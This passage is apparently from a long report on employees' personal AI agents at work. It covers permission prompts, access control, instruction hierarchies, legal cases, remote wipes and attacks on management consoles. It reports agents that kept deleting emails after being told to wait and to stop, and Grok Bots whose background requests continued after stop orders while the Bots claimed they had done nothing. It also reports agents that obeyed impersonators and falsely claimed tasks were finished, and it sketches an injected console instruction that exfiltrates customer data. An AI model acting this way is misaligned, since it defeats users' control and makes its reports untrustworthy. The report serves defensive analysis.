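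Anthropic was arguing for its own reviewer, and the testers might have taken more care with their own code. The result should still worry employers. Kim and colleagues assumed an approver who refuses every attack, but real employees would let many through.

Fatigue explains only part of the failure. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Prompting testers less often would not be enough, because they missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh.

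The wording of the prompts probably matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" is allowing whatever that script contains. A better prompt for the mail assistant would show that the reply contains figures from the confidential price list and will go to an address outside the company. Flow tracking can supply that information because it records the sources. In 39 of 45 attacks, Flowsh's first approval request was about the attack, so the user had no harmless prompts to click through first.

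An automatic reviewer can take over much of the routine checking, but one that misses 11 percent of dangerous commands shouldn't be the last safeguard. OpenAI advises against ever relying on such checks alone to prevent anything that must not happen automatically.

Employees also have little say in how commercial agents ask for permission. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had set that action to "Needs approval". They found that the products mostly offered either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer over which users had little control.

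### Agents that log in as the employee

A gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. If an employee saves her work password in Grok Bot's browser, the Bot can open the company's webmail as she would, without going through the gateway. Michael and Roesner found a similar gap inside ChatGPT. Its chat mode asked before every action covered by a permission rule, but they couldn't set any rules for the remote browser in its agent mode, which opened Gmail freely.

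Flow rules are also poorly suited to browsers. A call to send an email specifies the recipient, but a click at a given point on the screen could send a message, delete it or open an advertisement. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a screen by having the planning model write a branching plan before the agent processes anything on the screen. The adapted agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer them down the wrong branch of the plan, for example with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. An employer couldn't add this design to Muse or Grok Bot, because only the vendor can change how the agent works.

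The employer can fall back on conditional access. A vendor's cloud computer isn't enrolled with the employer and has no Secure Enclave that Apple would vouch for as one of the company's devices. If the mail service requires an enrolled device, a password saved in the agent's browser is not enough to log in. The same check is much less useful against other kinds of access:

| How the agent gets in | Does requiring an enrolled device stop it? |
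|---|---|
| Hosted agent with a saved password | Usually |
| Agent in a browser on an unenrolled home computer | Usually |
| Hosted agent with an OAuth grant | Usually not, because the employee passed the check on her own device when she clicked "Allow" |
| Local agent on an enrolled laptop | No, because the laptop passes the check |

An employer needs the consent settings in Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 to control OAuth grants, and software that can find the agent on enrolled laptops. Many employers have never required enrolment, partly because it shuts out employees who read work mail on an unenrolled phone or a borrowed computer.

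Some access rules work even if the employer doesn't know that an agent is in use or what it has read. For example, a payment system can require a second employee to confirm any change to a supplier's bank details, whether the request came from a colleague, her agent or someone who had taken over her account or agent. Employers introduced such checks to prevent fraud and mistakes by people. The checks slow everyone down a little.

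## Whose instructions the agent obeys

Access rules limit what an agent can do in a company's systems. What it tries to do there depends on whose instructions it follows, and a personal agent may have no reason to follow the employer's. A principal is a party whose instructions an agent is meant to follow. At least five parties have some claim on an agent that an employee brings to work, but not all of them are principals:

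| Party | Basis of its claim | How it can influence the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | She chose the agent and lends it her access | Gives it instructions and changes its settings |
| The agent's vendor | It makes the agent and often runs it | Trains or chooses the model, writes its standing rules, sets the defaults |
| The employer | The work data belongs to it | Restricts its own accounts, or gives orders to the employee |
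| The owner of another system the agent enters, such as a shop | The system belongs to it | Sets terms of use, blocks the agent, goes to court |
| Colleagues and outsiders | They write to the employee, or the files are about them | Only through text that the agent reads |

The employer probably has the best claim to the data, but it has much less influence over the agent than the employee or the vendor does.

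### Commands to a phone and requests to an agent

With device management software, an employer can send commands to an enrolled phone, and the operating system carries them out without needing the agreement of the employee or any app. When an administrator orders an enrolled iPhone to lock, the management server uses Apple's notification service to wake the phone. The phone then contacts the server over an encrypted connection, fetches the command, carries it out and reports the result. On her own phone, the employee can usually end the arrangement by removing the management profile, but she then loses her work mail as well.

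A personal agent normally has no channel for commands from the employer. If the employer emails all staff that AI agents must not copy files from the finance folder, the agent may read the email, but only as text in a mailbox, with the same standing as a newsletter. Treating the email as a command would be dangerous, because an agent that obeyed any message claiming to come from the employer would also obey an attacker's forgery. The agent's vendor would have to build a command channel that includes some way for the employer to prove its identity.

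Vendors can take a user's employer into account. SpaceXSI's *Use Grok Bot* says that people can't connect Grok Bot from X Chat, SpaceXSI's messaging service, if their email address is on a domain that their company manages. The same applies if their account with Cursor, which handles Grok Bot's accounts, belongs to a team. SpaceXSI can therefore tell that an address belongs to an organisation and change what the user may do. But this rule covers only one way of connecting the product, and it presumably doesn't stop an employee from signing up with a private address and adding her work mailbox later.

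### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The editions of late 2025 ranked instructions by where they came from:

1. **Root:** OpenAI's fundamental rules, which nobody else can override.
2. **System:** further rules from OpenAI, which can differ between products.
3. **Developer:** instructions from whoever builds a product on the model.
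4. **User:** instructions from the person using the product.
5. **Guideline:** default behaviour that a developer or user can change.

If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. It should treat instructions it finds in a file, on a web page or in a tool's output as information, unless a principal has told it to follow them.

OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions its models should follow doesn't list employers. An employer that builds its own agent on OpenAI's models can write the developer's instructions, which outrank the employee's. If the employee subscribes privately, she is the user, OpenAI writes the instructions that outrank hers, and her employer has no place in the ranking.

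In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the spec, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. OpenAI argued that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover.

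A model's use of judgement could help or hurt an employer. A model that takes intent into account may infer that the employee wouldn't want to break her contract by accident, and one that takes harm into account may consider the employer's interests. But an employer can't test judgement as easily as a fixed rule, and if the employee subscribes privately, the agent still follows her intent.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

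Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It names three kinds of principals: Anthropic, operators (who build products or services on Claude), and users. Claude should treat an operator's messages somewhat like those of a fairly trusted employer, and follow reasonable instructions even if the operator gives no reasons. It should trust users a little less by default.

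The order is not strict. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere.

Anthropic defines these roles by a party's position in the conversation, not by what kind of organisation it is. This has odd results at work:

- If a company sets up Claude for its staff, the company is the operator.
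- If a startup sells a personal assistant built on Claude, the startup is the operator, the employee is the user, and the employer is neither.
- If the employee runs OpenClaw with a Claude model on her own computer, she writes the standing instructions too, so she is both operator and user.

In the last two cases, the employer is what Anthropic calls a non-principal. Claude should consider the interests of non-principals and be honest with them, but it doesn't have to do what they ask. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take that fact into account when it decides what to do for its principals.

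### A file marked "internal only"

An employee has connected a personal agent to her work files and her private notebook app. She tells it to copy a product plan into the notebook so she can read it on the train. The first page of the plan is marked "Internal only".

This label is text in a file, and the employee is the principal who gave the instruction, so neither document makes the label a command. But it is still evidence that she may not be allowed to do this, and the two documents lead to slightly different ways of handling it.

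Under the Model Spec, the agent would start from what she wants. Her instruction is clear, she can already read the file, and the purpose seems harmless. The agent would probably make the copy and might mention the label. It would have more reason to ask first if the notebook were shared with others, because she might not have thought of that.

Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, a test that suits this case quite well. Its standards for such a professional include handling entrusted information and access responsibly, attending to relevant policies, and flagging a mistake while respecting the principal's final decision. A good human assistant would probably say, "This is marked internal. Do you still want it in your private notebook?" If the employee replied that her manager had agreed, Claude would probably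 copy the file.

The result depends much more on who set up the agent, and on what the employee reveals, than on which of the two companies made the model:

| Situation | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Personal agent, ordinary request | Probably copies the file, perhaps with a warning | Probably raises the label first, then copies if she confirms |
| Personal agent, and the file also contains the line "AI agents must not copy this" | No duty to obey the line, but a stronger reason to ask | The same |
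| Company agent whose standing instructions forbid such copies | Refuses | Refuses and tells her that it can't help with this |
| Personal agent, and she says the plan is for a competitor who has offered her a job | Should refuse | Should refuse |

These conclusions come from reading the two documents, not from testing the models, and a model may not behave as its maker intends. The documents also cover only some personal agents. OpenAI's applies to Dots, but neither covers Muse, which runs on Meta's own model.

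An employer also shouldn't count on a personal agent to report the copy, even in the competitor case. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should, at least for now, basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outside parties without authorisation.

### How well models keep to a ranking

Developers train models to follow these rankings, and researchers test the models by giving them two conflicting instructions. For example, the standing instructions might require answers in English while the user asks for French. The model passes if it follows the higher-ranking instruction.

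Models did poorly in early tests. On *IHEval*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhihan Zhang and colleagues with 3,538 examples from nine tasks, the best open model handled only 48 percent of conflicts between instructions correctly. *Control Illusion*, from the same year, found that whether an instruction came from the system or the user influenced models less than ordinary social cues did, such as a claim that the instruction came from someone with authority or expertise. At work, an email that begins "The chief executive needs this today" might therefore sway an agent more than the email's formal ranking should allow.

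Targeted training helps models handle conflicting instructions. In March 2026 OpenAI published IH-Challenge, a set of training tasks built around such conflicts. Training GPT-5 Mini on them raised its average score across 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. This cut the failure rate by almost two thirds, to about one in 17.

An agent in an office may also face more than two or three ranks of instructions, such as those from the vendor, the employee, her manager, a project's shared rules and another agent. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on 853 tasks in which up to 12 ranks of instructions conflicted. Leading models of early 2026 got about 40 percent right. The models available now are more capable, and few employees will give an agent 12 ranks of instructions, so the result doesn't show how often agents will fail at work. But it does suggest that an employer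 shouldn't try to solve the problem by adding itself as one more rank in a long list.

In the tests, the model is also told which source ranks higher. An agent at work often has to figure that out itself, because a message may not prove who wrote it.

### Agents that obeyed people who were not their owners

*Agents of Chaos*, which Natalie Shapira and colleagues published in February 2026, is the most detailed study of what happens when several people can talk to one person's agent. The researchers set up OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory environment. Each agent had an owner, a memory, an email account, file storage and the ability to run commands, and could talk to people on the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to use, mislead or break the agents.

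In one of the paper's eleven cases, people other than the agents' owners asked the agents to run commands, list files and hand over email records. The agents complied with most requests that didn't look obviously harmful. They had been told who their owners were, but often treated anyone who spoke to them as someone to help.

In another case, an owner's mailbox contained personal details, including a social security number. The agent refused when a stranger asked for the number directly, but forwarded the whole email unredacted when the stranger asked for that instead. The agent seems to have judged whether the request sounded sensitive, not whether the stranger was entitled to read the mailbox.

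In a third case, a researcher changed his Discord display name to match an owner's. In the channel where the agent had earlier messages from the owner, it detected that the underlying account was different and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no earlier messages to compare. There it treated him as the owner and followed his orders to delete its own files and hand over administrative control.

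A phone is much less intelligent than the agent, but it would have handled this better. It checks a passcode or a cryptographic key, which a stranger can't bypass by choosing a new name. The agent's software could similarly have checked the Discord account number before the model saw the message, but it left the decision to the model.

The study shows that such failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. The researchers were looking for failures and chose eleven cases to describe, though they also report attempts that the agents resisted. The agents had fewer protections than Muse or Dots, and the models are several generations old. But a better model wouldn't necessarily fix the weakness, because an agent can't rank people correctly if the software doesn't identify them.

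Someone who steals an agent's credentials doesn't need to persuade it. Krebs on Security (2026) reports a warning by Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester, that many users had exposed OpenClaw's web interface to the internet. An outsider could use it to read the agent's complete configuration file, including every key and token the agent used, and then impersonate its owner.

### Several colleagues and one agent

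The word "owner" is less useful when several people share an agent. For example, a manager on a marketing team might ask the team's shared Bot to hold back a press release while a colleague asks it to send the release now. The Model Spec and the constitution would normally treat both as users. Anthropic lets an operator give users authority over different areas, such as design for one and spending for another. Someone has to write down who has authority over what, and many teams have never done this even for their human members.

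SpaceXSI lets each person connect her own apps to a shared Team Bot, or lets the team set up one connection for everybody. The choice determines whose authority the Bot uses. With personal connections, a junior employee who asks for the sales forecast gets only what her own account can open. With a shared connection, she may get whatever the team's account can open, and the Bot has to decide whether she should see it.

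Everyone in a Slack channel can ask a Team Bot questions and give it information. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) promises that Bots "learn from everyone they work with". A colleague could therefore influence how the Bot later works for somebody else, perhaps just by mentioning that the team no longer needs approval for small orders. A careful employer would keep such rules in settings that only a named person can change.

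### Orders to stop

The simplest test of whether an agent obeys its user is whether it stops when told to, and personal agents have publicly failed it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but to wait for her approval. It began deleting them anyway. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and ended the program. She said the inbox was so large that the software had shortened the agent's working text to make room, and her instruction to wait was lost.

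In this case, the user could stop OpenClaw from the computer it ran on. The user of a hosted agent has only the controls the vendor provides.

The security researcher Ido Hoorvitch found in November 2026 that Grok Bot lacked such a control for work it started by itself. He works for NewCore, which sells a gateway for AI agents and so benefits from stories about uncontrollable agents. The French site Developpez reported in *Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés* that two Grok Bots connected to NewCore employees' accounts made 31 requests over five days that nobody had asked for, about three a day for each Bot. The requests went to the employees' calendar, email, Slack and GitHub accounts, among others.

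Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) explains how this happened. Grok Bot works in "turns", each of which is a pass through the usual agent loop with the user's credentials. A message from the user starts a turn, but the product also starts some automatically in the background. Then:

1. The employees told the Bots to stop, more than once.
2. The background turns continued, because users could not switch them off through the chat.
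3. The turns left no trace in the chat or its history.
4. When the employees asked, the Bots replied that they had taken no action.

The false replies may be unintentional. If a background turn leaves no record in the chat, the model that answers questions there may have no information about it and would then wrongly report that nothing had happened. Whatever the cause, an employer can't use an agent's own account of what it did as evidence. *Agents of Chaos* also found, in a different product, that some agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

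Press reports differ on whether the Bots got any data. The Developpez headline states that they accessed it. Kahan's *Three Israeli Studies, a String of Failures* (2026), on the Israeli news site Ynet, describes agents that "tried" to reach emails and calendars after users had refused. The figure of 31 doesn't settle this, because it counts requests, and a service can reject a request or return nothing. It is safest to call these requests attempts, probably to read data, since Grok Bot asks for permission before it changes anything in an app. The connected services' own logs would be better evidence than the headlines or the Bots' own accounts.

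Hoorvitch attributes the behaviour to the product's design rather than a software flaw. SpaceXSI had advertised this design when it launched Grok Bot 1.0 on 2 November under a headline promising that Bots "take on work without being asked", although the text below the headline mentions only that they offer to take it on. During setup, Grok Bot displayed a short message that it would continue working while the user was away and interact with connected apps. The message soon scrolled off the screen, and users did not have to agree to it. SpaceXSI's documentation mentioned background check-ins but not that they used the connected apps.

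NewCore reported the problem to Grok Bot's support team on 4 November. Eight days later, a switch for "proactive messages" appeared in the Cursor dashboard. It is on by default, but team administrators can turn it off to stop the check-ins. SpaceXSI did not respond to Ubergizmo's requests for comment, so the switch seems to be its only public response.

That was fairly quick compared with another case. Kahan reports that on 24 August the security company Profero told SpaceXSI about a flaw that let a single injected command take over a Bot's server, and that the flaw was still open more than 75 days and 240 updates later.

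For a company agent, the new switch rightly gives the decision to an administrator and enforces it outside the model. It is much more like a device management setting than a typed request is. But an employer can use it only for Bots on its own Cursor team. If an employee connects a private Grok Bot to her work calendar, the employer's remedy is to cancel the connection.

### A user's permission and an owner's

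An employee who gives an agent her password allows it to act for her, but she may not have the authority to let it into a system that belongs to someone else. American courts have dealt with this problem mainly in disputes between websites and companies whose software logs in for users.

The leading case is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Facebook users gave the company their login details and permission to use them. Facebook sent Power Ventures a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but the company got around the block. The court held that, despite the users' consent, Power Ventures' access to Facebook's computers after the letter was "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

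The judges compared this to a woman lending a friend the key to her safe deposit box. If he arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun, the bank may throw him out. Her permission to open the box doesn't give him a right to enter the building.

Amazon relied on the same law when it sued Perplexity, an AI company, in November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, contains an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon complained that the agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and continued after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. Perplexity answered that the agent acts for the customer and should have the same rights as the customer. It also accused Amazon of wanting customers to see its advertisements, which an agent can ignore. Both companies have a commercial interest, and Amazon sells through its own shopping agents.

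In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco provisionally sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of password-protected accounts. She found that Perplexity probably had the users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. Neither decision settled whether customers may send agents in their place.

Amazon raised the same objection when it blocked Muse in September 2026. The block puts Meta, a much larger company than Perplexity, on the agents' side of the dispute.

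An employer is in a similar position to Amazon. If it tells an agent's vendor in writing to stay out of its accounts, and the vendor continues to log in with employees' passwords, the employer can argue under *Power Ventures* that the vendor is breaking the law. Sending a letter takes little effort, and it gives a large vendor a reason to refuse logins to that company's domain. The employer's case would be weaker if the agent came in through an OAuth grant and the employer's own settings let employees approve any app, because the vendor could reply that the employer had allowed it.

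The same law gives the employer much less protection against the employee. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. This broke his department's rules, but the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. An employee who tells an agent to copy a file she is allowed to open is probably in the same position. She might be breaking her contract or trade secrets law, but she is unlikely to be violating the Act.

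### Loyalty to the employee or deference to the employer

One view is that a personal agent should be loyal to its user, much as a lawyer is loyal to a client. *AI Loyalty* (Aguirre et al., 2020) argues that AI systems in general should be designed to put their users' interests first and not quietly serve someone else's. The argument is strong for an agent that reads private messages and medical appointments as well as work email. An employee couldn't safely use such an agent if it also took orders from her employer, and she would have good reason to hide the agent.

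An employer's orders can also be wrong. US labour law protects the right of most private-sector employees to discuss their pay with each other. If a company marked a pay memo "Internal only" and every agent treated the label as binding, the agents would be enforcing a rule the company may have no right to make. An agent is poorly placed to judge which labels are lawful.

The case for deferring to the employer is narrower but hard to rebut. An employee doesn't own her employer's customer list, so she can't give an agent more authority over it than she has herself. Loyalty also doesn't normally require an assistant to help her breach her duty to her employer. If she hired a human assistant with her own money and brought him into the office, her employer wouldn't expect him to obey its managers, but it would expect him not to take confidential files, and it could refuse to let him in.

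That comparison suggests limited deference to the employer. A personal agent shouldn't accept commands from the employer or report on its user. But it should treat a label such as "Internal only" as a sign that the user's permission may not be enough, and ask the user before moving the file out of the employer's systems. The employee would only have to answer one question, and most accidental copies would be prevented. Someone determined to take the file could still do so by answering yes.

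An employer that needs more than this has to supply the agent itself. The employer is then the developer or operator, and its rules outrank the employee's. Even then, the model will usually, but not always, follow that ranking. For the most important files, the employer can attach the rule to the file itself. Microsoft's sensitivity labels, for example, can encrypt a document and let an employee view it but not copy text from it. Microsoft's Copilot checks that the employee has the right to copy text before it uses the document in an answer, and an outside agent that downloads the file normally gets an encrypted copy. But an agent that opens the document in a browser while logged in as the employee can still read what is on the screen.

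## Remote wipe, departing employees and attacks on the management system

A personal agent still follows an employee's instructions after she leaves the company, and it may still have access to the company's systems. When employees left or lost their phones, employers wiped the phones remotely. A wipe could fail without anyone noticing, and remote wiping required a console from which one person could erase thousands of devices.

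### How a wipe reaches a phone

An administrator selects the phone in the console and orders either a full wipe, which restores the factory settings, or a selective wipe, which removes only the work accounts, managed apps and settings. Microsoft calls the selective wipe "Retire" in Intune. The command reaches an iPhone the same way a lock command does. Apple's notification service wakes the phone, which then collects the command from the management server and carries it out. The notification contains nothing confidential, according to Apple's *Device management security overview*.

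A selective wipe takes less than 15 minutes to reach a phone that is switched on and connected, according to Microsoft's *Remove devices by using wipe, retire, or manually unenrolling the device*. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting device actions in Intune* explains that if the phone is offline, the command stays pending until the phone checks in or its management certificate, which lasts a year, expires. A thief can therefore avoid the wipe by keeping the phone offline, which leaves only the passcode and encryption to protect the data.

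The console can also show a wipe as pending after it has worked, because some devices erase themselves before they report back. An administrator who sees "pending" may not know whether the customer files are still on a missing phone.

Selective wipes have other gaps. If an employer manages only the work apps, Microsoft doesn't remove the work data from each app until the next time it runs. Work contacts that the phone's address book has already copied to another service stay there. Retiring a phone also doesn't cancel its access tokens, so a former employee may be able to sign back in to her Office apps. Microsoft suggests using conditional access to prevent this. Cancelling tokens matters more for a hosted agent, because it reaches work data only through tokens, passwords and keys, and cutting off its access mostly means cancelling them.

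### Rajaee v. Design Tech Homes

Saman Rajaee sold houses near Houston for the builder Design Tech Homes, which didn't provide phones and asked staff to use their own. He connected his iPhone to the company's Microsoft Exchange server for email, contacts and calendar. The company had no BYOD policy, according to Technology Law Source's *Texas federal court decision illustrates need for BYOD policies* (2014). After about a year he gave two weeks' notice, and Design Tech dismissed him immediately. Soon afterwards, its network administrator wiped the whole phone.

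Rajaee said he had lost more than 600 business contacts, family photos and videos, and his passwords. Courthouse News reported that he valued the losses at over $100,000, including $50,000 from losing the pictures of his home remodelling project. He sued in August 2013 under two federal and several Texas laws.

In November 2014 Judge Ewing Werlein rejected both federal claims, each on a narrow ground:

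- **The Stored Communications Act** protects messages in "electronic storage". An appeals court had already held that data a person keeps on a phone doesn't count.
- **The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act** lets a victim sue over a loss of at least $5,000, but it defines loss as the cost of responding to the damage and repairing it, or harm from an interruption of service. Rajaee had no evidence of money spent on a response, and the losses he could document didn't come from an interruption.

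The judge did not decide whether Design Tech had a right to erase the phone. He declined to rule on the state claims, which included theft, negligence and conversion (treating someone else's property as one's own), so Rajaee could bring them again in a Texas court. Courthouse News reported that the company had not violated his privacy rights, which makes the decision sound broader than it was. Smaniotto (2014), writing on a University of Richmond blog, called the ruling troubling because it seemed to leave employees with little recourse. That criticism is fair for federal law, but it gives too little weight to the state claims, which were still open.

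In *Advanstar v. Pollard*, another 2014 dispute over a former employee's wiped iPhone, a New York court refused to rule in the employee's favor without a trial, according to the Commercial Division Blog. Even employers who won such cases could spend a lot on lawyers over a few work emails.

### Why employers moved to selective wipes

A selective wipe avoids most of this dispute. On an iPhone, Microsoft's Retire command removes the management profile, the work email and its stored messages, the company's Wi-Fi and VPN settings, and its certificates. It leaves photos and personal apps in place.

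Phone makers have also limited employers' ability to erase employees' own phones. Google doesn't let a management service reset a personally owned phone that has a work profile. Apple still allows a full erase under its older Device Enrollment, but it designed User Enrollment for phones that employees own.

Selective wipes probably also made employers quicker to act. An administrator might hesitate for days before erasing someone's family photos, but removing a work profile can be routine on an employee's last day. A selective wipe works only if work and personal data have been kept separate from the start, which they weren't on Rajaee's phone and aren't in most personal agents.

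### An agent on the employee's last day

To disconnect a personal agent, an employer has to close each route the agent could use. It can do most of this without the employee's help:

| Step | What it stops | Can the employer do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disable the work account | New logins with a saved password | Yes |
| 2. Cancel OAuth grants and refresh tokens | A hosted agent's standing access to mail and files | Yes |
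| 3. Replace API keys | Any program that has a copy of a key | Yes, if it knows which keys she had |
| 4. End browser sessions | An agent that is already logged in | Yes, at each service it administers |
| 5. Remove scheduled jobs | Automations that run without her | Only those on company systems |
| 6. Delete memories, summaries and files | Later use of work data the agent has kept | No, if they are in her private account |

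Disabling the account first prevents the employee from logging in and clicking "Allow" again after the employer cancels the grants. Disabling the account is better than deleting it straight away, because deletion may remove the list of connected apps that the administrator needs for step 2. Changing the password is not enough, since Microsoft can keep a hosted agent's tokens valid when an employee changes her own password.

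Cancelling a refresh token doesn't necessarily cut the agent off immediately. The access token it already has may work until it expires, typically after about an hour. That is enough time to copy a large mailbox, so an employer that expects trouble should cancel the refresh token before telling the employee she is dismissed.

API keys and browser sessions take longer to revoke because they are scattered across services. An employee might have keys for the code repository, the customer database and a mapping service, and disabling her central login doesn't always cancel them. If she pasted a key shared by her team into OpenClaw, the employer has to issue a new one and update every program that used the old one. Websites also keep their own sessions, so an agent that logged in to the customer database on Monday may still have access on Friday, even though its owner can no longer log in anywhere.

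Scheduled jobs are the easiest to overlook. An agent may have left a script on a company server that runs every night under a shared account. The employer should find out what the script does before deleting it, because invoicing, for example, may depend on it. Some mail systems also still deliver messages to a disabled account, and a forwarding rule can send them to a private mailbox where the agent reads them.

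The employer has no access to a job running on Muse's or Grok Bot's cloud computer. After steps 1 to 4, the job can no longer fetch new work data, but it can still use the data it has already stored. For example, it might keep sending a weekly summary of customer negotiations for a while, based on old notes.

### What stays with the vendor

The agent's memories, summaries and saved files are stored on the vendor's computers under the employee's personal contract. If she joins a competitor and keeps the same agent, it may use her old employer's prices when it helps her write a proposal, even if she never asks it to.

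The consumer terms of OpenAI and Anthropic from 2025 give some idea of how long such data can last:

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| After the user deletes a conversation | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons | Removed from the company's systems within 30 days, with similar exceptions |
| What could last longer | Saved memories, which the user had to delete separately | Conversations the user allowed for training, which Anthropic could keep for up to five years |

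OpenAI could keep deleted conversations and screenshots from Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, for up to 90 days, which was longer than it kept deleted ordinary chats. These terms predate Dots, and an agent with its own cloud computer stores more kinds of data than a chatbot. An employer would therefore have to check the current terms for the particular product.

A court can also stop a vendor from deleting data. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order applied to personal accounts but not to ChatGPT Enterprise, and the duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. An employee who deleted work chats from a personal account in June would not have removed them from OpenAI's servers.

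Under both companies' terms, the countdown starts when the employee, who holds the account, deletes something. The employer can ask her to delete the work material and confirm in writing that she has. It can also write to the vendor, as the community bank did after an employee uploaded customer records, but a vendor may reasonably refuse to open a customer's private account at a former employer's request.

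Even a cooperative employee may find it hard to delete only the work data. Her agent might have stored a note that mixes work and personal information, such as "Can't visit Mum on Thursday, the Leeds contract closes that day." Deleting the agent's whole memory would remove the note, but also her medical appointments and everything else she wanted to keep. She faces much the same choice as Design Tech did with Rajaee's iPhone, between wiping everything and leaving some work data behind.

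Vendors could build something closer to a selective wipe. If the agent's software recorded which connection each memory came from, it could delete every memory from the work mailbox once the employer cancelled the agent's access. Systems such as CaMeL already track the sources of data during a task. The Leeds note draws on two sources, so vendors would need a rule for such cases, perhaps deleting the note and telling the user.

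A company agent avoids most of these difficulties because the employer holds the contract and can delete the agent's memory or pass it to a successor. But the employer then controls many agents from one console, and attackers have already exploited the equivalent consoles for phones.

### The attack on Norway's ministries

In 2023 attackers got into a computer platform shared by 12 Norwegian ministries through the software that managed the ministries' phones, Ivanti Endpoint Manager Mobile (the successor to MobileIron's product). CISA's *Threat Actors Exploiting Ivanti EPMM Vulnerabilities* (2023), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with its Norwegian counterpart, traces the attacks back to at least April. Ivanti released a fix on 23 July.

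The cause was a programming flaw. The server accepted commands from other software at some addresses without checking whether the sender had logged in. Anyone who could reach those addresses over the internet could read users' names and phone numbers, change settings and send new software to the phones. They could also see the phones' locations if the employer had turned on location tracking.

The attackers seem to have mainly wanted information. They listed the system's users and administrators and queried the ministries' staff directory so heavily that it recorded tens of millions of log entries. They also changed settings, though the two agencies could not establish which ones, and deleted some of the log entries that would have shown the changes. They then used the management system to reach at least one internal mail server that was not accessible from the internet. Norway's National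 Cyber Security Centre suspects that a second flaw, which Ivanti fixed on 28 July, helped them run their own commands.

The government first switched off email synchronisation on mobile devices. On 15 August it moved staff at all 12 ministries to a new email system and shut down the old one, according to the Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development's *Shutdown of e-mail solution following cyberattack* (2023). Neither official account includes the number of affected phones. Help Net Security's *Ivanti zero-day exploited to target Norwegian government (CVE-2023-35078)* reports that a few ministries, including Defence and Justice, did not use the platform.

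### The mass wipe at Stryker

On 11 March 2026 attackers erased tens of thousands of computers at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. In Stryker's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Kevin Lobo put the number at 40,000 laptops and also mentioned "people's phones". The company couldn't make products for almost three weeks, and some hospitals had to reschedule operations because patient-specific implants arrived late. Healthcare Dive quotes an analyst's estimate that quarterly sales fell about $317 million short of expectations.

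The attackers used a normal function of the management system. A week later, CISA (2026), with contributions from Microsoft and Stryker, warned of attacks that misuse legitimate management software and urged organisations to secure Intune. CISA didn't explain how the attackers got administrator rights. Press reports relayed in ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* (2026) describe an intruder who took over one administrator's account, created a second account with the highest privileges and sent the wipe command through Intune.

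Stryker at first found no malware. Its *Customer Updates* (2026) corrected this on 23 March, after investigators discovered a malicious file that had run commands and hidden the intruder's activity. The file could not spread, and nothing in the company's account suggests that it did the erasing.

Other figures for the damage are less reliable. Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, claimed that the attack affected more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. The Justice Department later said that Iran's intelligence ministry had used a Handala website to claim responsibility for a March attack of this kind, and a group running a propaganda campaign has reason to exaggerate. BleepingComputer, citing an unnamed source, reported that nearly 80,000 devices were affected within three hours. That could be consistent with Lobo's figure, which covers only laptops.

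BleepingComputer also reported that some employees had enrolled their own devices and lost personal data. Like Rajaee, they lost it to a remote wipe, but an attacker sent the command instead of their employer. If the employer can order only a selective wipe of a phone, an attacker using the employer's console should be able to do no more, so the limits that protected employees from their employers would have protected them here too.

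### Consoles for many agents

An intruder with administrator access to an agent console could erase things and, depending on the product, might also be able to change the agents' standing instructions, connect new apps or switch off approval prompts. For example, an attacker could add one line telling a company's 5,000 mail assistants to send a copy of every customer summary to an outside "archive" address. Because no laptops would go blank, employees might not notice for months.

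The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution normally rank instructions from the company that sets up an agent above the employee's, which would help the attacker. A model might refuse something plainly harmful, but archiving looks like ordinary business. The better a model is at following this ranking, the more reliably it would carry out the order to archive. Training against prompt injection wouldn't help much either, because the line would arrive through the same channel as the company's real instructions.

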